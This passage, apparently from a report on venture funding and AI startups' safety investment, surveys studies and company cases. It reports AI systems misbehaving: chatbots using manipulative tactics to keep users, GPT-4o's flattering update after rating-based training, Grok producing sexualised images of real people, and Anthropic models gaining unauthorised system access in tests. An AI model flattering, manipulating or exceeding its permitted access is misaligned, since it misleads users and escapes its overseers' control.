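The grab and the plea put people off, but the most effective tactic, the promise of one more thing, didn't measurably increase their desire to leave the app. The small difference between 43 and 46 could easily be due to chance. Participants did rate this promise as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. Fear of losing customers may therefore stop a company from using the crudest tactics but not subtler ones.

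These figures measure what people said after reading one exchange, not whether they later cancelled a subscription. The chat experiment is also weak evidence that the tactics make a company grow, because it measured less than two extra minutes in a single paid session, and users who meet the same tactic every night may tire of it. To settle the question, a companion-app company would have to run a long test on its customers, comparing those whose chatbot uses the tactics with those whose chatbot doesn't.

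### An update that users liked

OpenAI, which has far more users to test on than any startup, made a similar mistake in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* noted that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the company's systems score the model's answers, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that score well. For this update, OpenAI added a score based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been holding the flattery back.

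Before the launch, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their behaviour and ratings with those of people on the old version. The users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The results of the company's automated tests were also good, but none of the tests it used to approve launches measured sycophancy. Its safety tests could block a release, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. Some expert testers who had talked to the model said it felt slightly off.

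OpenAI weighed the testers' impressions against the favourable numbers and launched the update. The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". Its first post said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

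This is the multitask problem applied to a model instead of an employee, since OpenAI rewarded approval at the expense of honesty, which is harder to measure. The company doesn't say how many people took part in the test or how strongly they preferred the new version. The update lasted only a few days, so no one knows whether the testers would have used ChatGPT more over a year. The episode shows that a harmful change can pass a user test, but not that flattery would have been good for business.

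OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, as reasons to block a launch even when user tests look good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers and add tests for sycophancy. A startup could adopt the rule on blocking launches without spending money, but keeping it might mean giving up growth just before a funding round. Quillon would also have to decide whose impressions to trust, since it has no experienced testers on staff and its founders badly want the launch to go well.

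### How much growth investors would see disappear

At the growth rates venture investors expect, a startup can quickly make up for a small loss of users. One that doubles its users every year adds 0.5% in less than three days, so an investor would be unlikely to notice if a safeguard caused a one-time loss of that size, similar to the early fall in watch time at YouTube. A loss of 9.2%, like the fall in time spent on Facebook when researchers hid toxic posts, would set the startup back by about seven weeks. That is a serious delay for a company with 18 months of runway, though no worse than the two months of runway that a safety specialist's salary could use up.

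Both figures are for a single loss, after which the company grows as fast as before. A safeguard that made each new user less likely to stay or to invite friends would lower the growth rate, so the gap would widen every month. The platforms in these experiments already had enormous numbers of users, so the results provide little evidence about that risk for a startup.

All of these experiments tested users, so they don't show how investors would respond to such a loss. Researchers could study this by asking venture investors to rate profiles of invented startups whose growth and safety work vary at random. One version of Quillon might grow by 6% a month with a chatbot that nobody has tested on children, and another by 5% a month with a chatbot that has passed an outside audit. The ratings would show how much growth investors would give up for the audit. To encourage honest answers, the researchers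 could promise to introduce each investor to real startups that resemble the ones they rated highly. The study would measure which companies investors choose to fund, but not how hard they push founders after joining the board.

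## Surveys and interviews with AI startups

Researchers can also ask AI startups directly how much they have raised and what they have done to prevent harm, as Bessen, Impink and Seamans did for *Ethical AI development* (2022). According to its abstract, startups with funding beyond the seed round were more likely to have a set of ethical principles, but the paper's tables suggest the opposite.

### What the startups reported

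The survey ran from January to March 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. Bessen and colleagues wrote to founders and other executives at 3,790 AI startups around the world, and 225 (6%) replied. These companies were about four years old and had 36 employees on average, although almost half had ten or fewer.

The main tables cover 160 startups, and 58% of them had ethical AI principles. Of all 160, 23% had turned down business because of their principles, 21% had stopped using some training data for the same reason, and 7% had dismissed an employee over them. These figures look low partly because they include startups that had no principles to act on. Among the 93 startups with principles, about 40% had turned down business, 35% had stopped using some training data, and more than half had taken at least one of the three steps.

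*Ethics and AI Startups*, a short summary of the same survey by Bessen, Impink and colleagues, gives different figures: 30% of startups with principles had dismissed an employee and 9% had turned down business. The two figures are probably swapped, since the paper's own table shows only ten startups that had dismissed anyone.

The survey is useful because it covers both whether startups have ethics principles, which are easy to adopt, and whether they have made sacrifices such as refusing a customer or giving up data. But it records only whether a startup ever did these things, so a company that refused one small order counts the same as one that gave up half its revenue. The ethics questions dealt mainly with bias and data, and none covered safety staff, testing before launch or delayed releases. Startups with something good to report may also have been more willing to reply, in which case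 58% is too high. Bessen and colleagues corrected for the age and location of the startups that replied, but could not correct for their interest in ethics.

### Funding and principles

After adjusting for size, location and the likelihood of replying, startups that had raised a Series A or later round were 25 percentage points less likely than the others to have principles, a statistically significant difference. Startups that had raised any money by the end of 2019 were 6 points less likely to have principles, but that gap could easily be due to chance.

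The claim in the abstract seems to come from a further analysis, which includes both kinds of funding and an "interaction" term for startups with both. That term is positive, at 0.37, and Bessen and colleagues conclude that startups with both kinds of funding had relatively high rates of adoption. But an interaction term measures only how far the combined effect differs from the sum of the two separate effects. Comparing startups that had both kinds with startups that had neither requires adding all three terms.

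| Funding | Terms to add | Chance of having principles, compared with startups that had neither |
|---|---|---|
| Any money by the end of 2019, but no Series A | −0.470 | 47 points lower |
| Series A or later, but no money by the end of 2019 | −0.062 | 6 points lower |
| Both | −0.470 − 0.062 + 0.366 | 17 points lower |

On the most generous reading, startups with early funding were 30 percentage points more likely to have principles if they went on to a Series A. But this may rest on a labelling error. If the table is right, an analysis of early funding alone should show a gap of more than 30 points, because most startups with early funding hadn't reached Series A. The simpler analysis found a gap of only 6 points. Swapping the labels on the first two terms would make the two analyses agree, but the results would no longer support the generous reading. With either labelling, startups with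 both kinds of funding come out 17 points less likely to have principles than those with neither.

The paper covers too few later-stage startups to conclude that a Series A makes founders abandon their principles. Its summary table puts 11% of the 160 startups, or about 18, at Series A or later. (The text gives 24%, but the table lists that figure for seed funding.) With 18 companies, a 25-point gap amounts to four or five of them answering differently.

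The research team doesn't seem to have relied on the funding claim for long. The abstract of the version published at a conference later that year, *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, doesn't mention funding at all. *Ethics and AI Startups* says that prior funding "does not appear to be related" to adopting principles, and that is the safest conclusion from these data. Larger companies did have principles more often: 75% of those with more than 50 employees, against 60% of smaller ones. (Both figures are above the overall 58%, so they must leave some startups out.)

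### Technology partners and privacy law

Getting data from another technology company under an arrangement and having experience with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, both predicted whether a startup had principles more reliably than funding did. The table gives the difference associated with each, in percentage points. "Unclear" marks results that don't meet the usual standard for ruling out chance.

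| What the startup had done | Gets data from a technology company | Has experience with GDPR | Had raised money by the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted principles | +23 | +24 | −6, unclear |
| Turned down business | +23 | +8, unclear | +13, unclear |
| Dropped training data | +15 | +18 | −7, unclear |
| Dismissed an employee | +10 | +5, unclear | +1, unclear |
| Considered diversity when choosing data | +19 | +12, unclear | +5, unclear |
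| Trained staff to recognise bias | +5, unclear | +14, unclear | +2, unclear |

Bessen and colleagues suggest that large technology companies, which published their own principles early, may pass them on to startups through accelerators and cloud-computing deals. They may also prefer to share data with startups that already have principles. It is plausible that large companies pass on their principles, because a supplier that can cut off a startup's data has more immediate power over it than a court does. However, the survey asked only about "other technology firms", some of which may have been small.

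The results for costly actions are weaker than they look. Only startups with principles could have acted on them, so anything associated with having principles will also tend to be associated with acting on them. A startup also counted as having GDPR experience if it had deleted data to comply with the law, and it could have reported the same deletion again as dropped training data. The other signs of GDPR experience were creating a compliance job and moving resources into compliance, which are both easier for a company with money. Neither characteristic explains much about which startups had principles, since the models account for only about 3% of the variation.

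The funding column contains one hint that a longer runway makes it easier to refuse a customer. Startups with early funding were 13 percentage points more likely to have turned down business, but the result is too uncertain to rely on, and Bessen and colleagues don't report the same comparison for Series A funding. Startups in five cities with many venture capital firms, including San Francisco and London, were at least 44 percentage points more likely to have turned down business. If investors' demand for growth discouraged such refusals, startups in these cities should have been less likely to refuse. But that estimate is very imprecise, and startups near venture capital firms don't necessarily have venture capitalists on their boards.

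How much a company depends on data may matter more than who funds it. Of the 58 startups without principles, 45 used neural networks, which usually need a lot of training data. Startups without principles were also more likely to call data the most important resource in their market. A rule against using certain data hurts companies that depend heavily on data more, so they have a reason not to adopt one.

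Employees can also push a company to adopt AI principles. In *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, Ahmed and Jia (2024) collected the AI principles of more than 8,700 companies. They argue that companies adopt principles to attract AI scientists, who are scarce and tend to favour responsible practices. A startup that has just raised a large round and needs to hire could therefore publish principles as a recruiting tool, whatever its investors think.

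### Do investors reward costly actions?

The 2021 survey examined whether funding leads to ethical behaviour, and a larger follow-up, *The Role of Ethics in AI Startup Product Development* (Impink, 2024), examined the reverse. Of the 4,593 startups contacted, 376 (8%) responded. Having an ethics policy was not associated with raising more venture capital, but startups that had taken ethical actions, such as dropping data or turning down business, were more likely to raise more.

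According to *Start-ups and AI ethics*, a summary of the working paper by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the researchers counted how many kinds of action each startup had taken, including seeking expert advice, training staff about bias, looking for more representative data and hiring women or minority programmers. Taking one action made little difference to funding, but startups that had taken three or more had significantly more funding. The researchers think investors ignore a policy because it is an easy signal to send, whereas they can see whom a startup hires.

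If investors do reward these actions, founders have less reason to worry about spending money on them before a funding round. But growth could explain the pattern just as well. A fast-growing startup attracts investors and also hires more programmers, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is a woman. A company with money to spare can also afford experts and training. The researchers controlled for region, size and earlier funding in parts of their analysis, but these only roughly indicate how promising a company looks to an investor. Most of the actions on the list also cost little compared with postponing a launch.

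### What investors wanted to hear

Surveys of this kind can't show how an investor's wishes reach the people building a product. *Artificial Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Winecoff and Watkins, 2022) draws on interviews with 23 founders and staff at 20 American AI startups. All the startups had raised less than $50 million or had not gone beyond Series B. Many worked in healthcare, business analytics or fitness.

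The interviewees complained that investors cared a great deal about whether a company used AI and very little about how well. Some investors had technical expertise, but most couldn't judge the product or weren't interested in the details. One interviewee thought junior staff at venture firms were afraid of passing on the next Lyft and having their boss bring it up five years later. Two who tried to impress investors with their scientific methods heard the work dismissed as a "science project" or a "high school project".

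Investors and clients also wanted high accuracy figures, and 90% seemed to have a special appeal. One interviewee described switching from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy if necessary to reach 90%. A model is right under "top 3" if the correct answer is among its three best guesses, and under "top 5" if it is among its five best. Suppose Quillon's chatbot has to work out why a pupil got a sum wrong, and the true reason is among its first three guesses 84% of the time and its first five 91% of the time. Quillon could advertise 91% by switching measures, without improving the chatbot.

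Another startup took care to train and test its model on varied data so that the model would work on more kinds of cases. It lost credibility because its accuracy figures looked worse than those of competitors that used more uniform data. Askell and colleagues describe this problem, in which companies don't profit from safety that buyers can't recognise.

Most interviewees told outsiders what they wanted to hear and tried to keep to their own standards inside the company. They advertised "AI", a term many of them thought meaningless, but checked their data carefully, and one startup had academics test its models independently. Winecoff and Watkins call this concealment, a term from a theory of how organisations respond to outside pressure. This implies that a startup can be more careful than its pitch suggests. But the evidence for the careful work comes from the same people who admitted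 to exaggerating elsewhere, and nobody checked their models for the study.

Others resisted openly. One ended talks with an investor who wanted a different exit from the one she had planned. Another looked for investors who were "not afraid to lose certain revenue" and said the company had refused client requests it was uncomfortable with.

Six of the interviewees had doubts about venture capital. One had worked at a startup whose investors wanted press coverage to help raise the next round at a higher price, although the business needed to grow slowly. Another pointed out that AI products need expensive data labelling and constant monitoring after release, and that investors used to ordinary software may set deadlines that leave too little time for either. Because monitoring is also how a company would notice that its product was hurting people, this is the most direct account in the interviews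 of how staged financing could reduce safety investment, although the interviewee was talking about sound methods in general.

Five interviewees had used crowdfunding, which they liked because its many small investors have little direct control over the company. Others relied on revenue or grants. Winecoff and Watkins argue that founders can resist investors when they have other ways to survive. One interviewee said that investors were so eager to back AI that "they find you". A seed-stage company in a boom might therefore be freer to protect its users than a Series B company in a slump. Some founders welcomed venture investors for their expertise and contacts.

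These numbers can't be generalized to all startups because Winecoff and Watkins recruited partly through their own contacts. After crowdfunding and regulation came up in early interviews, they also sought more companies with experience of them.

The interviews also help explain why startups in the survey that had experience with privacy law were more likely to have AI principles. Most interviewees approved of privacy rules, and some saw them as an advantage over slower rivals. They were much less happy with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves AI medical devices in the United States. Several looked for loopholes or stayed in areas where the rules were unclear. One founder's company gave up AI products that she believed could save lives, partly because of the cost of approval, and moved to a more profitable business.

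Cost was an obstacle to FDA clearance. One interviewee thought the FDA asked for fairly little data but that clearance was expensive, and another would have applied as soon as possible if it had cost less. A larger funding round could help a company in that position pay for independent scrutiny it already wanted.

### Prototypes and later practice

A startup with a prototype and a few hundred users can easily put off safeguards until it has a real product. Kemell and Vakkuri, who study software companies, note that ethical problems can come from early decisions, such as those about a product's business logic. If Quillon designed its prototype around keeping all of a child's conversations, it would have built the rest of the product on those records by the time its Series A money arrived. Kemell and Vakkuri add that the cost of AI ethics to software companies is still unclear, so a founder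 who wants to budget for it early has little information to work from.

Practice has changed since the 2021 survey by Bessen and colleagues. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies, published between 2019 and August 2025, of people who build AI products. In the earlier studies, many developers didn't think fairness had anything to do with their work, and those who tested for bias often did so on their own initiative or after a public scandal. Studies from 2023 onwards describe specialist jobs and regular testing much more often. Much of this work was therefore improvised at the time of the survey, and the share of startups with principles may well be higher now.

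Startups still struggle more than large companies to give this work organisational support, but size and regulation don't guarantee that support. Deng and colleagues found that companies in finance, recruitment and healthcare often formally required fairness testing without assigning anyone qualified to do it. Some companies have gone further and made good documentation part of an employee's performance targets. This is one way to address the problem of paying managers only for growth, although some staff worry that the documents will become a box-ticking exercise.

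The review also supports the survey's finding on privacy law. Developers in Europe were consistently more aware of responsible AI than those elsewhere, and many said they had first learned about it through GDPR. However, developers can be aware of responsible AI without their company spending anything on it, and most of this research relies on what people say. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two used controlled experiments.

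### What investors say they ask now

In 2023, some venture capital firms were working with the US Commerce Department on responsible-AI guidelines for themselves and the startups they fund, according to Axios' *VC firms working with D.C. to "self-regulate" AI startup investing* (2023). The effort was partly a reaction to investors having funded social media without thinking about its side effects.

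*Pioneering VC Survey* (Fehlinger, 2026) reports on a more recent survey of 56 venture investors, conducted between September 2025 and February 2026. Of these investors, 73% thought that companies with stronger responsible AI practices were more likely to succeed financially. The figure was 83% among those with more than five years' experience. Yet fewer than half included responsible AI in due diligence, the checks an investor makes before buying shares, according to UK Private Capital's *Field Notes from SuperReturn Venture* (2026). Only 14%, or about eight investors, rated their own firm's ability to assess AI risks as good, and 27% thought their firm had enough expertise (ImpactAlpha's *VCs agree responsible AI is good business*).

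These investors were probably more interested in the subject than most. Project Liberty Institute's *Venture Capital Tools for Responsible and Impactful Investment in AI* (2025) explains that the organisers distributed the survey through two networks devoted to responsible and impact investing, one of which has more than 700 members. Reframe Venture, which led the research, had hoped for 100 replies. It also offers investors training in responsible AI, so it benefits if they feel they need it. The 73% is therefore probably too high for venture investors in general. Fewer than half of the surveyed investors check during due diligence, and the share among all venture funds is probably lower still.

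Pressure may also come from venture funds' own backers, such as pension funds. Three in four backers surveyed in 2025 were concerned about systemic risks from AI across the funds they back (ImpactAlpha's *Investing with AI, investing in AI*). About half of the 56 venture investors expected responsible AI to come up the next time they raised a fund, and fund backers in the United States have begun to ask direct questions about it. A pension fund has more reason than a venture fund to care about harm to outsiders, because it owns a small part of many other businesses that an unsafe AI product could damage. But it doesn't sit on the startup's board and may hear about a problem only after the venture fund does.

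In December 2025 the survey's organisers released a set of due-diligence questions for investors, adapted to a startup's sector and funding stage. An investor who used them with Quillon would ask how it handles data, whether it depends too heavily on one supplier's model, and what could damage its users' trust. A founder who expects those questions has a reason to prepare good answers before the next round. How much she spends on them depends on whether a bad answer would lose her the investment. An investor worried about missing the next Lyft may ask about safety and invest anyway.

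## Four AI companies and their investors

Character.AI, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic are better documented than the startups in these surveys, because courts, regulators and reporters have examined them for years. The records cover who funded and controlled each company, and what it did about safety before and after something went wrong.

### Character.AI and its teenage users

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas left Google in 2021 to start Character.AI, where people chat with fictional characters, often created by other users. In March 2023, the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz led a $150 million Series A that valued the company at $1 billion. The round was about ten times the median Series A in Walker's 2026 figures. Character.AI had a few dozen employees and did not yet sell subscriptions, so its investors were presumably paying for its technology and the hours people spent talking to the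 characters.

At that size, a safety specialist's salary shortens a company's runway by only days. Yet Character.AI's product had been open to the public for two years when the company announced, in October 2024, that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy. Both had been hired within the previous six months. Other employees may have done some of this work earlier under different titles.

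Character.AI has disclosed little about its board. In August 2024, Google hired several of the startup's leaders, including both founders, and licensed its language model in a deal that valued the startup at $2.5 billion, as Metz reported for Bloomberg. Most of Google's money bought out Character.AI's shareholders, according to The New York Times. If so, the Series A investors got back about two and a half times their money in 17 months.

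Two months after the Google deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to a Character.AI chatbot. In Shavell's model, a victim can collect only from the company that caused the harm. But Character.AI had a rich partner that could pay, which may have made lawsuits more worthwhile.

| Date | Pressure on Character.AI | Safety measures |
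|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia's lawsuit | Messages directing users to a suicide-prevention line, a notice after an hour of use, and changes to the model for minors |
| December 2024 | A lawsuit by two Texas families | A separate, more restricted model for teenagers |
| March 2025 | Lawsuits continuing | Weekly emails telling parents how long their children used the app and which characters they talked to |
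| October–November 2025 | More lawsuits and questions from regulators | A two-hour daily limit on chats for under-18s, then a ban on open-ended chats by 25 November |

Character.AI probably had some of these measures in preparation before the lawsuits, since it announced the first group on the day the press reported Garcia's case. The ban is harder to explain without legal pressure. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) connected it to the legal claims. According to Futurism's *Scratch That*, the company cited news reports and regulators' questions in its announcement but didn't mention the lawsuits. The company called the ban "the right thing to do" (IBTimes UK's *Character.AI Bans Teen Chats with Chatbots*) and offered teenagers tools for making videos and comics with the characters instead of chats.

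The ban was costly but limited. Character.AI's chief executive said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users. The company also had to identify these users, and Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how it would do so. A teenager who claimed to be an adult and got past the age checks could carry on as before.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle Garcia's case. By then, the investors who sold in 2024 had already been paid. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the terms, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the two companies also settled with other families "in principle". The companies didn't announce how much they would pay, so other startups can't use the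 case to estimate what neglecting safety costs.

### OpenAI and the money that depended on its legal form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019, it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their returns, and the nonprofit's board kept control. Microsoft invested about $13 billion without getting a vote on that board.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Shortly before a planned sale of staff shares, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The board reinstated Altman within five days, and most of its members left. Investors without votes and employees with shares to sell had more influence than the board, which formally controlled the company.

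Later investors made their funding conditional on OpenAI restructuring. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and press reports said that investors could ask for their money back if it didn't become a conventional for-profit company within two years. In March 2025, it announced a round of up to $40 billion led by the Japanese company SoftBank, which could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI hadn't restructured by the end of that year. This was staged financing tied to a legal milestone rather than a growth target. Neither set of reported terms included a comparable penalty for a safety failure.

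OpenAI's investors didn't get everything they might have wanted. The company first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that idea in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In the restructuring that October, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of a new public benefit corporation and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft held about 27%. Under the terms agreed with Delaware, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when deciding safety and security questions. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation, which is to balance the two, but the directors still judge what the mission requires.

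OpenAI's best-known safety promise predates all of these terms. In July 2023, OpenAI created a team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. Computing power is the scarcest resource at a company like OpenAI, so keeping the promise would have been a large sacrifice. But OpenAI didn't publish how much computing power it had secured or how much the team used, so outsiders couldn't check whether it kept the promise.

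Both leaders of the team left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that the team never came close to getting 20% and that managers repeatedly refused its requests. Altman replied publicly that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. The four years were not over, and OpenAI may have spent the computing power on safety research elsewhere in the company, but it published no figures showing this.

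The conditions investors set in 2024 and 2025 came too late to have caused this failure. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT had become extremely popular, and the chips researchers used couldn't also serve customers or train the next model. That pressure also comes from growth, but it arises inside the company. It resembles the multitask problem, since usage is easier to measure than progress in alignment research.

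Some of the harms that followed resembled Character.AI's. Families sued OpenAI over suicides that followed long conversations with ChatGPT, and the overly flattering model of April 2025 had passed the company's user tests. In 2026 OpenAI also took a more expensive kind of precaution, stopping some of its training for two weeks in August. After a research model gained limited access to the internet, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its own *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). The company says frontier training now runs without live internet access.

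A startup growing 45% a quarter that fell 12 days behind schedule would have about 5% less revenue on any given date. This is only an illustration, because a pause in training doesn't stop sales of existing models and OpenAI may have made up some of the time. But it suggests that the pauses cost far more than a new policy document. The pauses also came after incidents, so they show what OpenAI will give up once something has gone wrong.

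### Two or three safety staff at xAI

Elon Musk started xAI in 2023 and raised roughly $40 billion by January 2026, including $5 billion of debt. He controlled the company throughout. xAI registered in Nevada as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025. In March 2025 xAI absorbed the social network X, which gave its chatbot, Grok, hundreds of millions of potential users.

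The Washington Post reported in February 2026 that xAI had only two or three people working on AI safety for most of 2025. Employing a hundred specialists at $250,000 a year would cost $25 million, or 0.125% of the $20 billion funding round xAI announced that January. The newspaper also reported that managers tracked "user active seconds", a growth metric for how long people talked to Grok, while the company relaxed its limits on sexual material. When critics pointed out the lack of a safety team, Musk replied that safety was everyone's job. Some companies do spread safety work across departments, and a count of dedicated safety staff would leave out that work.

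Later events suggest that nobody at xAI was doing enough of it. In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it posted the results publicly. xAI could have checked in minutes whether Grok would do this. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The estimate depends on how the group defined a sexualised image, but even a tenth of that number would be a major failure.

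On 9 January, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate images in replies. Five days later, it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures to show real people in revealing clothing. By then, Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok and the British regulator had opened an investigation. Musk said he was not aware of any naked images of minors generated by Grok, and that Grok would refuse illegal requests.

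Investors hardly reacted, as far as outsiders can tell. xAI announced its $20 billion round on 6 January, in the middle of the scandal, though the investors had probably committed their money earlier. In February, Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI at a valuation of $250 billion, up from the roughly $230 billion reported for the January round. The higher valuation is weak evidence of what investors thought, because Musk controlled both companies.

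SpaceX then raised $75 billion in a stock market listing in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A month earlier, the heads of three public pension systems, which together manage more than $1 trillion, had objected to the control that SpaceX reportedly planned to give its management. NYC Comptroller (2026) called the planned structure the most management-friendly ever brought to American public markets at that scale.

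### Anthropic's share classes

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and set up the company in 2021, partly because they wanted more emphasis on safety. It raised $124 million in its first large round and later took billions from Amazon and Google, neither of which got a board seat. By May 2026 investors valued it at $965 billion. Anthropic (2026) reports that its listing in November raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company, and that seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chip designer NVIDIA, separately bought another $26 billion of shares.

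Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that American companies file before they list, describe "a novel capital and corporate governance structure". Its main parts are these:

| Class of share | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and earlier investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
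| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board | No |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The trust's members are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Four of its five seats are filled. The holders are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls this group a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". He concludes that the founders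 can overrule the trust if the employees support them.

Each Anthropic founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. Together the founders own about a tenth of the company, but their single F share lets them outvote everyone else. They could give away 98% of their stock and keep that control. If most of them can't agree on how to vote, the F share is voted the way the public votes, and it disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days. Quillon's founders would be unlikely to get such terms from a venture fund, because Anthropic could negotiate them only while investors were competing to invest.

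### One promise weakened, another kept

Anthropic made its main safety commitment in September 2023, when it published a safety framework with rules for testing its models and responding if they proved dangerous. It promised to pause training if a model's capabilities outran the company's safeguards. In February 2026, it replaced that promise with a more conditional one, to delay development if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also committed to publishing regular risk reports and a list of safety goals.

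Jared Kaplan, a founder, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while competitors carried on, which is the same logic as in the racing models. Anthropic had raised $30 billion earlier that month, but no public evidence shows that investors asked for the change, and they couldn't have forced it through a vote. Companies face competition for customers, staff and computing power whatever their share structure.

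That same month Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for all lawful purposes, because those could include mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic over that designation in August, but an appeals panel upheld the government's decision in September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Anthropic tells investors that the dispute could damage its reputation and lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

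Refusing a customer of that size is costly, and Anthropic did it before the harm it feared had occurred. The refusal also won the company admirers, some of whom may have become customers, so the net cost is unknown. Anthropic weakened a promise about training in the same month that it kept one about military use, which makes it hard to rank on a scale from careless to careful.

Four of Anthropic's own models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, according to the filing, as reported in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic says it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own or trying to evade oversight.

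### What Anthropic tells its investors

The risk section of Anthropic's filing is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 for Meta's. The risks it lists include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic says that its success depends on having the best models, and that their abilities could "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Its models already write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to detect it.

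Anthropic warns that the harm from a catastrophe could be so large that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" could cover it. Even a company worth more than a trillion dollars could not pay full damages for a harm of that size. Anthropic also warns that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation", which gives any company a reason to say less about the risks.

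Anthropic says that holders of the shares on sale "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" put to a vote, or the choice of directors. It adds that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance "the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" against the interests of people its conduct affects and its mission of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

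Several critics see little in this that would bind the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic is "downplaying their willingness to pay real costs for safety" to sound like a normal business. By his reading, it won't slow development of the most capable models unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to build self-improving AI. Experts interviewed for ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said the company has wide freedom to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said the real test comes "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing covers AI's risks to shareholders but not to everyone else, and that Anthropic's public benefit reports describe effort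 instead of results.

Some of this criticism would apply to any prospectus. Lawyers write these documents to protect a company from shareholders who later lose money, so they list dangers at length and avoid promises. But Delaware law supports the critics' larger point. Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit and public benefit, and at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the offering price of $83, that is about 24,100 Anthropic shares. Someone harmed by a Claude model could sue over the harm, but not over the directors' failure to balance profit and public benefit.

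The public benefit duty may work better as protection for directors who want to be careful. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties if they had refused Musk's very high offer out of distrust. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused it. Similarly, if Anthropic's leaders want to delay a model, the duty protects them from shareholders who would prefer to launch it, though it doesn't require them to be careful.

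Investors seemed unconcerned by the warnings or the structure. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty might lead some to pay less for the shares. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, asked Anthropic to postpone the listing until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development (Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*). Before the filing, an Anthropic researcher quit, warning that the leading labs were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*). The offering still set a record, and the shares rose on their first day. Investors might have believed the warnings and bought anyway, since shares in a rival would do no better in a catastrophe.

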